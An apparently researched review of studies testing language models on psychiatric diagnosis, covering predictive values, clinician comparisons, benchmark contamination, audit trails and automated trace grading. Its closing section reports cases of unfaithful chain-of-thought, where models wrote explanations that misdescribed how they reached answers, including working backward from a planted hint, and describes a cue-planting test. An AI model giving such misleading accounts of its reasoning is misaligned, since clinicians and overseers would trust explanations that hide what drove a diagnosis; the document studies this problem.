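GPT-4o's direct predictions had a sensitivity of 62 percent for depression (41 of 66) and a false-positive rate of 10.7 percent (100 of 936). Suppose a university used them to screen 1,000 students, of whom 20 were depressed. The system would flag about 12 of the 20 depressed students and about 105 of the other 980. Only about 11 percent of the flagged students would be depressed, which is the system's positive predictive value (PPV) in this population.

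With PsyCoT, the system would flag about nine depressed students and nine others, so a positive result would be right about half the time. However, it would miss 11 of the 20 depressed students instead of eight. The same error rates give very different predictive values elsewhere:

| Prevalence of depression | PPV, direct | PPV, PsyCoT |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 48% |
| 6.6% (MAGI's participants) | 29% | 76% |
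| 36% (Houston site of the DSM-5 field trials) | 77% | 96% |

At 36 percent prevalence, the problem becomes false negatives. PsyCoT would classify about 836 of every 1,000 patients as not depressed, but 202 of them, or 24 percent, would have depression. These calculations also assume that the error rates stay the same, which is optimistic for a psychiatric clinic. Many patients there without depression have another disorder with similar symptoms, so false positives would probably be more common than among students.

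### Models and clinicians rating the same interviews

Bi and colleagues did not compare their models with clinicians working under ordinary conditions. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (July 2026) made that comparison for individual symptoms. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews. Ten models and 108 clinicians then rated the 100 symptoms of the AMDP, a system widely used in German-speaking psychiatry, as absent, present or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists spent about three hours per interview agreeing on the reference ratings.

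Most of the clinicians were early in their careers, and 71 percent were doctors still training in psychiatry. They watched the videos, while the models read transcripts. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from late 2025, had the highest overall accuracy. The main comparison used GPT-5.1, taking the majority answer from three runs:

| Interview | Clinicians' average | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% |
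| Mania | 68% | 76% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% |
| All three | 68% | 72% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.1 ranked at the 64th percentile of the clinicians, whose scores ranged from 36 to 89 percent. The researchers call its result an upper bound because they tried several models and settings on the same three interviews and selected the best. Other models did much worse, including DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models in MAGI's test, which scored about 50 percent.

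The average also understates the clinicians' accuracy as a group. Using their most common rating for each symptom gives 69 errors in 300 ratings (about 77 percent correct), compared with 84 errors for GPT-5.1 (about 72 percent correct).

The direction of the errors differed too:

| Experts' rating | Rating given | Clinicians' errors | GPT-5.1's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not assessable | Absent or present | 44 | 33 |
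| Absent | Not assessable | 3 | 28 |
| Present | Not assessable | 2 | 9 |
| Absent | Present | 14 | 9 |
| Present | Absent | 6 | 5 |

The researchers describe opposite patterns of error, with clinicians inferring too much from incomplete information and GPT-5.1 too often declining to judge. Their description of GPT-5.1 is well supported, since the model wrongly answered "not assessable" 37 times and the clinicians only five. But GPT-5.1 also gave a definite answer 33 times when the experts considered the symptom not assessable, so it did not reliably decline to judge when it should have.

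The test's design explains part of the model's apparent caution. Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as motor restlessness, depend on watching the patient, and GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" for 63 percent of them. That answer is reasonable given only a transcript, but it counted as an error whenever the experts could judge the symptom from the video. Leaving out these nine symptoms raised the model's accuracy on schizophrenia from 60 to 66 percent. A smaller difference remained on the other symptoms, where GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" 19.4 percent of the time, while this was the clinicians' most common rating 11.4 percent of the time.

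Because the errors only partly overlapped, the researchers simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs, whose members disagreed on 35.5 percent of ratings. For each disagreement, they replaced the two ratings with a single rating from a random member of the pair, a board-certified psychiatrist or GPT-5.1.

| Interview | Random member of the pair | Board-certified psychiatrist | GPT-5.1 |
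|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% correct | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat because, when two clinicians disagree, at most one is right, so choosing between them at random cannot average more than 50 percent accuracy. The comparison with board-certified psychiatrists is more informative, but it used ratings from only three to nine of them per interview. The simulation also does not correct cases in which both clinicians made the same mistake. Its results are a good reason to test the arrangement with real clinicians, who might not accept the model's rating.

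### From professional summaries to patients' own words

Interview transcripts are harder to diagnose from than the tidy case descriptions in many tests. *MentalBench* measures this difference by including both professional summaries, which state all the relevant facts, and first-person accounts in everyday language, which emphasize some symptoms and omit others.

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and by 3.7 points for larger ones. The newest models in the test date from 2025:

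| Model | Professional summary | Patient's account | Two diagnoses possible | Only one possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.7% | 64.9% | 34.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.7% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 80.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.0% | 88.5% | 9.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 88.2% | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% |

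When patients told their own stories, the best models lost between three and six points, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini improved. The benchmark's developers conclude that performance "collapses" in this setting, which is too strong for the best models. The steepest losses were on particular disorders, especially ADHD and the schizophrenia spectrum.

The patient accounts also reward models for diagnosing a disorder when the symptoms described don't meet the DSM-5 threshold. The accounts' developers deliberately kept the symptoms below that threshold, although two experts checked that enough information remained to identify the intended answer. A model that declined to diagnose for lack of evidence would score zero on these cases. In Xu and colleagues' terms, many of the correct answers would be unsupported.

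The last two columns show the larger weakness, which is that the models could not tell when the evidence was sufficient to separate the disorders. In these cases, a model could select one or more diagnoses, and its answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually chose one diagnosis even when the facts left two open, while Qwen 3 8B almost never narrowed its answer to one. Models did well on the clear cases when instructed to choose exactly one diagnosis, so they were able to separate the disorders when the evidence allowed it.

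These habits affect the overall ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, with 62.7 percent, but more than half the benchmark consists of cases with a single possible diagnosis, which favors models that commit to one. If the four types of case counted equally, GPT-5.1 would come first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 would also rank above Claude Sonnet 4.5. A clinic that sees many unclear cases therefore has little reason to choose a model by the published ranking.

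### Real interviews with cancer patients

Tests on real clinical interviews are less common. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, September 2026) reported results for 101 adults receiving cancer care at three South Korean hospitals. Psychiatrists rated 39 items from 0 to 3 while interviewing the patients. The items covered psychiatric and physical symptoms and how much these interfered with daily life. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same items from the transcripts, producing 3,931 ratings per model.

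| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation with the psychiatrists | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| Sensitivity | 85.7% | 87.9% | 82.5% |
| Specificity | 95.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 81.8% | 75.6% | 73.2% |

The intraclass correlation measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the other rows, a score of 2 or 3 counts as clinically significant. An independent psychiatrist rerated 30 of the cases, and the new ratings had a correlation of 0.911 with the original ones, so GPT-4o came fairly close to a second human rater. Claude and Gemini both found significantly more symptoms per patient than the psychiatrists did.

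Kim and colleagues also had a psychiatrist review every disagreement about whether a symptom was clinically significant. The psychiatrist judged 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's disagreements, 29.2 percent of Claude's and 33.2 percent of Gemini's to be ambiguous, meaning that the patient's words did not clearly support either rating. The most common cause of the definite errors in all three models was misjudging severity, such as how often a symptom occurred or how much it interfered with the patient's life.

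These results are stronger evidence than any test with actors or synthetic patients. The transcripts had never been public, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them during training. But the results are for symptom ratings, not diagnoses. Only 18 patients had a major depressive episode, 87 percent of the sample were women, and most had breast cancer.

Kim and colleagues also gave each model the part of the interview where a symptom came up, along with the full transcript. They found these passages using the time stamps on the psychiatrists' ratings. In practice, a system working alone would have to find them itself.

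### When the transcript contains the answers

In the Korean study, a psychiatrist asked about a symptom and scored the answer. The model then had to predict that score from the same answer. Psychologists call it criterion contamination when the material used to make a prediction overlaps with what determined the correct answer. This overlap inflates the apparent accuracy.

In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by interviewing 110 people twice. The first interview was a life history, with broad questions about education, relationships, health and plans. The second consisted of ten questions about depression adapted from the MINI, and the answers supplied the reference scores. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2023 or 2024, predicted those scores from each transcript.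 Participants also completed the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the PHQ-8.

| GPT-4 Turbo's predictions | From the diagnostic interview | From the life history |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for individual symptoms | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with the number of symptoms recorded in the diagnostic interview | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with the participant's PHQ-9 score | 0.53 | 0.55 |

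The diagnostic interview helped the model considerably in reproducing that interview's own scores, but it did not help the model predict what the same people reported on a separate questionnaire, the PHQ-9. The other two models showed the same pattern. Even the human-scored interview correlated at only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so a model that copied the interview scores perfectly could not have predicted PHQ-9 scores much better than these models did.

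Li and colleagues conclude that a near-perfect score on a diagnostic interview measures how well a model works as a second rater (reliability), not whether the ratings reflect the patient's condition (validity). They consider the life-history results impressive because correlations above 0.3 between different methods are strong by the standards of psychological testing. The life history included questions about sleep and eating, but removing those symptoms from the analysis barely changed the results. The participants came from a university, and results might differ for people with severe depression.

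For a system such as MAGI, contamination is only partly a flaw in the test. MAGI is meant to ask the MINI's questions and score the answers, and matching a trained reader of the same transcript shows that it can do the scoring. The match does not show that the diagnosis is right. If a patient conceals a manic episode, the psychologist and the model will both read the same misleading answers and agree. The overlap is even greater in synthetic benchmarks, because a program chooses the diagnosis first and a language model then writes the case to fit it.

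### Cases the model may have seen before

If a case has been published, its answer can also reach the model through the training data. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 5,188 questions compiled from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. GPT-5 averaged 84.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning mode, 83.7 percent. Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that the books were probably in the models' training data, so some correct answers may come from memory. They decided against rewording every item because that would have made the cases less authentic.

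The same concern applies to Sarma and colleagues' studies of decision trees and self-verification, which used vignettes from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, one of the books in PsychiatryBench. Their comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute scores, because memorizing a case can raise a model's score under every method.

Memory does not give the models every answer. When a PsychiatryBench question required the complete set of specific disorders, the best models, including GPT-5, were exactly right only 45 percent of the time. GPT-5 scored 88.2 percent on the benchmark's open-ended diagnosis questions, but those were scored differently. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated how similar each answer was to the book's, and a partly correct diagnosis could earn credit. Llama 3.3 was also one of the 15 models tested, which Fouda and colleagues list as a limitation.

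The newest models given diagnostic or symptom scores in these studies date from late 2025. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to grade explanations that older models had written. Scores on PsychiatryBench generally rose with a model's release date, so models from late 2026 would probably score higher. A higher score would still not show whether the cases were in the model's training data or whether the reference diagnoses were correct.

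### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

Reference diagnoses can be unreliable even when experts make them. *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Raballo, Ravenda and Mira, 2025) tested nine models on two written cases that an earlier study had given to leading international psychiatrists. Only 33 percent of the psychiatrists had diagnosed both correctly. The six larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, got both right, while the three small ones mistook the subtler case for a depressive disorder.

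Raballo and colleagues conclude that the larger models match the best third of the psychiatrists. Two cases are far too few to establish that, and both had been freely available online since 2024. Two-thirds of the psychiatrists, all leading figures in the field, disagreed with the official answer to at least one case. Either they are often wrong or the official answer is debatable, and we can't tell which from a model's score.

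The DSM-5 field trials give an idea of how much this matters for depression, where two clinicians who interviewed the same patient had a kappa of 0.28. Suppose that every patient has a true diagnosis, and that clinicians are equally accurate and make independent errors. The correlation between one clinician's diagnoses and the truth is then the square root of the agreement between two clinicians:

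√0.28 ≈ 0.53

A system that was always right would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.53 with a single clinician's diagnoses. A developer who saw that score would probably try to improve the system, but could raise the score only by training the system to reproduce the clinician's mistakes.

MAGI's models scored above 0.53 on depression, and far above it on other conditions, because their reference diagnoses came from two psychologists who shared standards and judged the same recorded interviews. The psychologists reached a kappa above 0.85 with each other after practicing together on 150 cases and meeting weekly to align their standards. In the field trials, each clinician conducted a separate interview. The difference is greatest for generalized anxiety, which had a kappa of 0.20 in the field trials and between 0.83 and 0.94 for MAGI's models with PsyCoT. MAGI's figures don't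 include the disagreement that arises when a second interviewer asks different questions or the patient gives different answers a week later.

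## What can be checked in a recorded trace

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model sets out its steps from the evidence to the diagnosis. It is one part of an audit trail, which also stores the inputs, rules, software versions and human decisions that someone else would need to check the diagnosis later. A reviewer can use these records to find an invented quotation, a wrong count or a criterion that nobody considered. Reading the trace cannot show whether the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote down.

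### What an audit trail should hold

Bi and colleagues intend each MAGI judgment to document the answers that met the criterion, how the system applied the rules on duration and exclusions, and any uncertainty that a clinician should review. A reviewer who finds a mistake also needs to trace it to its source, which takes more entries:

| Entry | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the model received it | Text that someone removed or reworded before the model read it |
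| Model version, prompt version and settings | A change in results that comes from the software and not the patient |
| Quotations with their positions in the transcript | Invented quotations, and remarks that mean something else in context |
| A judgment for each criterion | A criterion that nobody considered |
| The text of the rule applied, with its edition | A misquoted threshold or a letter from the wrong edition |
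| Missing and unclear items | Silence that the system treated as a "no" |
| The reviewer's changes, with reasons | A mistake that recurs across patients |

The audit trail should include the exact text given to the model, because developers often edit transcripts first. *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (Ye, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested a depression-scoring system on interviews stripped of timestamps, filler words and everything the interviewer said. Removing the interviewer's questions makes sense because they can give away the correct score, but a reply such as "not really" can't be interpreted without the question before it. A reviewer who opens the original interview will see that question and may assume that the model received it too.

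A family name such as "DeepSeek" does not identify a specific model. *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* uses the name for a 7-billion-parameter chat model that was at most 29 percent accurate on depression interviews. The DeepSeek model in MAGI's tests was DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models tested.

Quotations are easiest to check when the system copies them word for word, because a program can then search the transcript for them. In MentalHospital, Yang and colleagues require each simulated patient's reply to come with exact copies of the medical record entries it draws on.

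In MentalHospital, when a model requests a medical test, the answer "NONE" can mean either that nobody performed the test or that it found no obvious abnormality. These two outcomes need separate values because only a normal result helps to rule out a medical cause. Denied and unmentioned symptoms also need separate values.

### An audit of MAGI's anxiety record

The generalized anxiety record discussed earlier has four entries, labeled A, B, C and E. The table compares them with the six DSM-5 criteria. The assessments are based on that comparison, not taken from Bi and colleagues, who present the case as an example of transparent reasoning and print only what they consider its core.

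| DSM-5 criterion | Printed evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A. Excessive worry on more days than not for six months | Worry "every few days" | Too infrequent, and no duration given |
| B. Difficulty controlling the worry | "I find it very difficult to control my anxiety" | Supported |
| C. At least three of six symptoms | Stomach spasms, frequent nightmares, fatigue | Met only if all three count separately |
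| D. Distress or impairment | "Inappropriate attitudes during communication" | Weak, and listed under E |
| E. No substance or medical cause | None | Partly claimed in the discussion, but not shown |
| F. No better explanation by another disorder | None | Not shown |

Adding up the days on which the participant worried, as MAGI did, does not show that Criterion A is met. The criterion requires worry on more than 90 days in six months, and someone who worries every third day does so on about 60.

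The mistake may lie in the rule itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Bi and colleagues summarize the requirement as "pervasive worry for six months", which leaves out "more days than not". If MAGI used that version, the error could affect every patient. MAGI may instead have had the full criterion and misapplied it, perhaps only in this case. The printed record does not include the rule's text, so a reviewer can't tell which happened.

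The quotation also begins partway through a sentence. The participant may have said that severe episodes occur every few days, on top of milder daily worry. If the trace recorded the quotation's position in the transcript, a reviewer could look up the full sentence.

**Criterion B.** This is the best-supported entry, although the participant may never have mentioned self-help. The record adds "despite self-help attempts" after an arrow, which suggests the phrase is part of the analysis, but the discussion merges it with the participant's words.

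**Criterion C.** The record puts nightmares and fatigue on a single line, so the count depends on two decisions:

| | Nightmares and fatigue count separately | They count as one symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach spasms count as muscle tension | 3 | 2 |
| Stomach spasms do not count | 2 | 1 |

Only one of the four combinations reaches the three symptoms the criterion requires. Bi and colleagues defend the link between spasms and muscle tension as "visceromotor equivalence reasoning", but clinicians usually use "muscle tension" for tense or aching muscles, such as those in the neck and shoulders. Asking the participant one more question would have settled this. The other three symptoms on the DSM-5 list (restlessness, poor concentration and irritability) do not appear in the printed record. If the participant has one of them, the criterion could be met without the spasms.

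The quotation about communication, cited for Criterion D, does not show whose attitudes were inappropriate, how serious the problem was or whether anxiety caused it. A plain statement of distress would have been better evidence, since the criterion accepts either distress or impairment.

The apparent use of a DSM-IV letter matters if software reads the record, because a program that expects DSM-5 letters would treat the entry under E as a check for substances and medical conditions. The record would still be incomplete if all of it were read as DSM-IV, because that edition's exclusions, D and F, are also missing.

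**Criteria E and F.** The negative medical history that Bi and colleagues mention does not cover caffeine, other drugs or other mental disorders. The frequent nightmares, for example, are a reason to ask about PTSD.

The diagnosis may well be right. Bi and colleagues do not report the psychologists' diagnosis for this participant, but 95 to 99 percent of the four models' generalized anxiety diagnoses with PsyCoT matched the psychologists' own. A system can therefore agree with experts nearly every time and still produce a record that would not justify the diagnosis to another clinician. A clinician with only this record should ask more questions before accepting or rejecting the result.

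### Scoring a trace against the manual

Auditing every record by hand takes time, so developers have tried to automate it. *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* describes a method called evidence-guided diagnostic reasoning (EGDR) and two scores meant to automate the audit of its written analysis.

The Knowledge Attribution Score (KAS) measures whether individual claims agree with a graph of DSM-5 facts. A language model splits the trace into short claims, and each claim receives a value c:

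- 2 if the graph supports it
- 1 if it goes somewhat beyond the graph
- 0 if the graph has nothing relevant
- −1 if the graph contradicts it

The system multiplies c by a match score m, which averages how similar the claim's wording is to the graph's and how well the medical terms correspond. It adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

KAS = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σcm))

Because the formula adds up the claims instead of averaging them, a longer trace can score higher simply by including more correct textbook statements. The table shows what happens if every claim has a match score of 0.8:

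| Claims in the trace | Sum | KAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One supported | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Three supported | 4.8 | 0.99 |
| Three supported, one contradicted | 4.0 | 0.98 |

A trace with no claims gets a KAS of 0.50, and directly contradicting the manual lowers the score by only about 0.01 once three other claims are correct. The published scores also cluster near the top. In the developers' analysis of their settings, three-quarters of the traces scored above 0.94.

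The graph contains no information about the patient, so the statement "fatigue is a symptom of depression" gets full credit even if the patient never mentioned being tired.

The Logic Consistency Score (LCS) rates the reasoning as a whole from 0, for reasoning that contradicts DSM-5, to 3, for fully correct logic and a correct conclusion. The developers encode the required number of symptoms, the core symptoms and the exclusions as functions that a computer could run, but they prompt a language model to apply them to the trace. That model can therefore miscount symptoms, just as the model that produced the trace can.

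A weighted average combines the two into a Diagnosis Confidence Score (DCS):

DCS = 0.75 × KAS + 0.25 × (LCS / 3)

With these weights, a trace whose logic contradicts DSM-5 can still score almost 0.75. The developers chose these weights partly because weighting logic more heavily penalized valid reasoning that did not follow the expected structure.

In one printed example, the logic check correctly gives an LCS of 0 to a model that diagnoses major depressive disorder from four symptoms, none of them a core symptom. With a KAS of 0.582, the formula gives a DCS of 0.437. The reported DCS is 0.291, which fits equal weights of 0.5. An audit trail that stored the version of the scoring rule would explain the difference.

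The developers tested EGDR on D4, a collection of 1,339 conversations between clinicians and patients. Experts had labeled the symptoms, depression severity and suicide risk, but the test also needed DSM-5 diagnoses. The developers used GPT-4o-mini to generate these from the labeled symptoms, so "accuracy" here means agreement with another language model's diagnoses.

| Model | Accuracy, direct question | Accuracy, EGDR | Average DCS, EGDR |
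|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 88% | 0.77 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 77% | 0.73 |
| OpenBioLLM | 31% | 76% | 0.67 |
| MedLlama | 65% | 68% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 21% | 29% | 0.56 |

EGDR improved accuracy for all five models, but by a large amount only for OpenBioLLM. It also helped the three models tested on MDDial, a set of 235 conversations about physical illnesses such as asthma, whose reference diagnoses did not come from a model. The MDDial result makes the benefit of structured reasoning more believable in general, but not in psychiatry specifically.

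The confidence score (DCS) is harder to use. Correct answers tended to score higher than incorrect ones, so a low score is a reason to look more closely at a case. But Gemini and MedLlama both had an average score of 0.77, even though their accuracy differed by 20 percentage points. A clinician who read 0.77 as a 77 percent chance of being right would underestimate one model's accuracy and overestimate the other's.

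### Traces that a program can check

EGDR needs a language model to check its traces because they are ordinary prose. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write its reasoning as a list of named steps, each with its inputs and outputs. The steps look like computer code but are not executed. A separate program checks the list for problems.

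The main test used medical calculations. The model read a note about a patient and calculated a score from a set of rules, such as one that adds a point for patients above a certain age. This resembles a DSM-5 symptom count, since the model has to find each fact, apply a rule to it and add up the results. If the model lists eight rules but evaluates only seven, a program can detect the omission without any medical knowledge.

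| Check | Traces that failed | Correct answers when failed | Correct answers when passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data-extraction step for each rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rule scores added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |

When a check failed, the answer was wrong about three times in four, so a failure is a useful warning. A pass is much less informative, because more than half of the answers that passed were also wrong. The addition check, which failed most often, caught only about a quarter of the wrong answers. In many of the others, the model probably took the wrong fact from the note and then processed it correctly.

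Some errors that a program finds do not affect whether the answer is counted as correct. On a second set of problems, which used formulas, 49 percent of traces failed an exact check of the arithmetic, but their answers were right as often as those of the other traces because the test allowed small deviations.

The same kind of program could check a DSM-5 record for the following:

- every criterion has a judgment, including the exclusions
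- every quotation appears in the transcript at the stated position
- the symptom count equals the number of symptoms marked present
- no single statement counts as two symptoms
- the letters and thresholds match the stated edition

These checks would find the missing exclusions and the wrong letter in MAGI's printed record. They would miss the two errors that matter most for the symptoms, which were counting stomach spasms as muscle tension and treating "every few days" as often enough, because catching those requires understanding what the words mean.

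Leng and colleagues also tried a check that needs no handwritten rules. A statistical model learns which sequences of steps are common, and the program flags unusual ones. With one version of this check, answers to the rule-based problems were correct 57 percent of the time in the most typical third of traces and 32 percent in the least typical third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same problems were correct somewhat less often in the typical traces, but the difference was not significant.

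In psychiatry, such a check could also flag correct traces, because a patient with a rare combination of disorders may need an unusual sequence of steps. That is acceptable if the flag leads a clinician to look at the case, but not if the system automatically replaces the answer with a more typical one.

Leng and colleagues generated extra answers for the least typical traces and found no significant improvement over a single answer. They suggest that the model may be unable to solve the problems that the check flags.

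### A second model as auditor

Ye and colleagues use a language model as the auditor because it can judge meaning, which a simple program cannot. Their system has four agents. The first extracts symptoms from the transcript, the second retrieves relevant psychiatric criteria, and the third works out a PHQ-8 score between 0 and 24. The fourth, the auditor, compares the reasoning with the patient's words and can revise the score.

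On 37 test interviews, the system's average error with the Qwen2.5 model was 5.02 points on the PHQ-8, compared with 5.35 when a single prompt did everything. Without the audit agent, the error was 5.24, so the audit reduced it by about 0.2 points. The average error is still about as large as a PHQ-8 severity category, which spans about five points.

The benefit may be small because all four agents run on the same underlying model and are likely to share its misreadings.

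Ye and colleagues print three cases in which the audit agent intervened:

| Patient's main complaints | Sum of the item scores | Score before audit | Score after audit | Patient's own PHQ-8 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion, insomnia, no appetite | 18 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Pressure at work and school | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Poor sleep and low energy | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first case, the system gives six symptoms the maximum of 3 points each. One of them is slowed behavior, which does not appear in the printed dialogue. The audit agent calls this item "slightly over-scored" but "partially supported", and describes a selective recalibration. Yet the total stays at 18, and the record lists no new item scores. A clinician reading the audit note could easily believe the system had found and fixed the problem.

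Removing the unsupported item would have lowered the score to 15, further from the patient's own score of 20. A developer who judged the auditor only by its average error would therefore have a reason to keep the invented symptom.

In the second case, the item scores add up to 2, but the reasoning agent reports a total of 6, and the audit agent changes this to 4 without mentioning the sum. Detecting this mistake doesn't require a language model. In the third case, the audit agent works as intended. It objects that the system inferred slowing from a remark about working less efficiently, and its revised score is closer to the patient's own.

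Ye and colleagues report that unsupported symptoms or evidence appeared in 7.6 percent of cases with the full system, compared with 29.7 percent with direct questions. The reduction may be real, but the first case is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. The cases also suggest that a program should check sums and quotations, while a model or a person should judge what the quotations mean.

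### Grading the written reasoning

A model can learn to write traces that look thorough, so a grader has to avoid rewarding appearance. The grading rules that Yang and colleagues wrote for MentalHospital give no credit for length, fluent writing, formatting or technical vocabulary. The grader starts at the highest grade, 5, and moves down until the answer fully meets a level's requirements, while quoting evidence and listing omissions.

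The grader assesses diagnostic rigor by checking whether the answer applies the content of the criteria, supports its main judgments with facts from the case, compares competing diagnoses criterion by criterion and reaches its conclusion through steps a reader can follow. An answer that only mentions DSM-5, a diagnostic code or the name of a disorder cannot receive a high grade. Under these rules, a phrase such as "visceromotor equivalence reasoning" would receive no credit by itself.

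Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to apply the rules. It gave the same grade for diagnostic rigor as three experts on 87.5 percent of test cases, up from 47.5 percent before training. The test included only cases that the experts had graded unanimously, so agreement would probably be lower on cases that divided them.

However, good grades for rigor did not correspond to correct diagnoses. The last column below gives a score out of 100, which is higher when the right disorders are nearer the top of the list.

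| | Diagnostic rigor (1–5) | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists and psychology experts | 2.54 | 83.2 |
| Medical trainees | 2.33 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 49.9 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 2.44 | 43.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.14 | 26.4 |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, received the best grade for rigor and by far the worst diagnosis score in this table. The experts probably wrote down less of their reasoning, which would lower their grades without affecting their diagnoses. QwQ-32B could also argue carefully and still reach the wrong diagnosis because its interviews brought out only 30 percent of the relevant information in the patients' records, compared with 82 percent for the experts.

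### Errors that a complete trace still hides

A trace can be complete and consistent even though the interviewer never asked an important question. In one MentalHospital case, a patient mentions feeling anxious and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asks whether the sounds are like someone whispering or come from outside. Qwen3-14B offers sympathy and asks the patient to say more, but does not ask about the sounds. It recovered 12 percent of the information about the patient's mental state, compared with 76 percent for GPT-5.5. A trace based on Qwen3-14B's interview could contain accurate quotes from the patient and correct judgments on every anxiety criterion, but no assessment of psychosis.

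The same problem affects medical tests. GPT-5.5 requested only 23 percent of the examinations in the patients' records, while the experts requested 92 percent. Listing missing items in the audit trail helps only with items the system has identified as necessary. For example, a form for generalized anxiety has no field for hallucinations, so the audit trail would not list them as missing.

Patients may also leave something out or give a false answer. Suppose a patient takes steroid tablets for asthma. The tablets can affect mood, but the patient answers "no" when asked about medication because the question seems to be about psychiatric drugs. Nothing in the trail would look wrong, because it would contain the question, the exact answer, its position and a judgment that follows correctly from that answer. A pharmacy record or a relative could reveal the mistake, so the trail should identify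 which facts come only from the patient.

Finally, a system can repeat the same misreading for every patient. If MAGI always counted stomach spasms as muscle tension, running it again would give the same answer, and its records would be consistent with one another. A check for unusual traces would also miss the error, because the misreading would be part of the typical pattern.

Such an error is easier to find across many records than in one. A clinic could search its audit trails for every case in which a stomach complaint counted as muscle tension and count how many diagnoses depended on that link. Stored corrections would also help, since several reviewers might reject the same link for different patients. But if reviewers accept the link each time, the trail will contain only approvals, with no sign of a problem.

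## Whether the trace reflects how the model decided

A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Checking the trace against the transcript and the manual does not establish this. Suppose a referral letter describes a patient as depressed, and the system lists five depressive symptoms with genuine quotations. If the system would have diagnosed depression from the same letter and only three symptoms, the letter determined the diagnosis. A trace that omits the letter is unfaithful, even if every line in it is accurate.

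A trace is faithful if it describes how the model reached its decision, whether or not the text supports that decision. For example, MAGI's trace may be faithful in describing how the model treated stomach spasms as muscle tension, even though that was a poor judgment.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision, even if it leaves out some internal calculations. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 made central claims that depend on the written reasoning being faithful.

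### How a model can justify an answer it reached another way

A language model performs a very large number of calculations to choose each word, and only the word appears in the text. The words need not describe the calculations. The model has also learned from many written explanations, so it can produce a typical one for almost any answer.

Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model partly relied on memorized patterns for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked it how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

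In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backward from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4, but its written solution appeared to work forward from the problem. A diagnostic system could do the same by starting from a diagnosis of depression and looking for the fifth symptom it requires.

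### Testing a trace with a planted cue

The basic test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, and change nothing else.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the cue appears in the written reasoning as a reason for the answer.

A typical cue, from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), is "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C."

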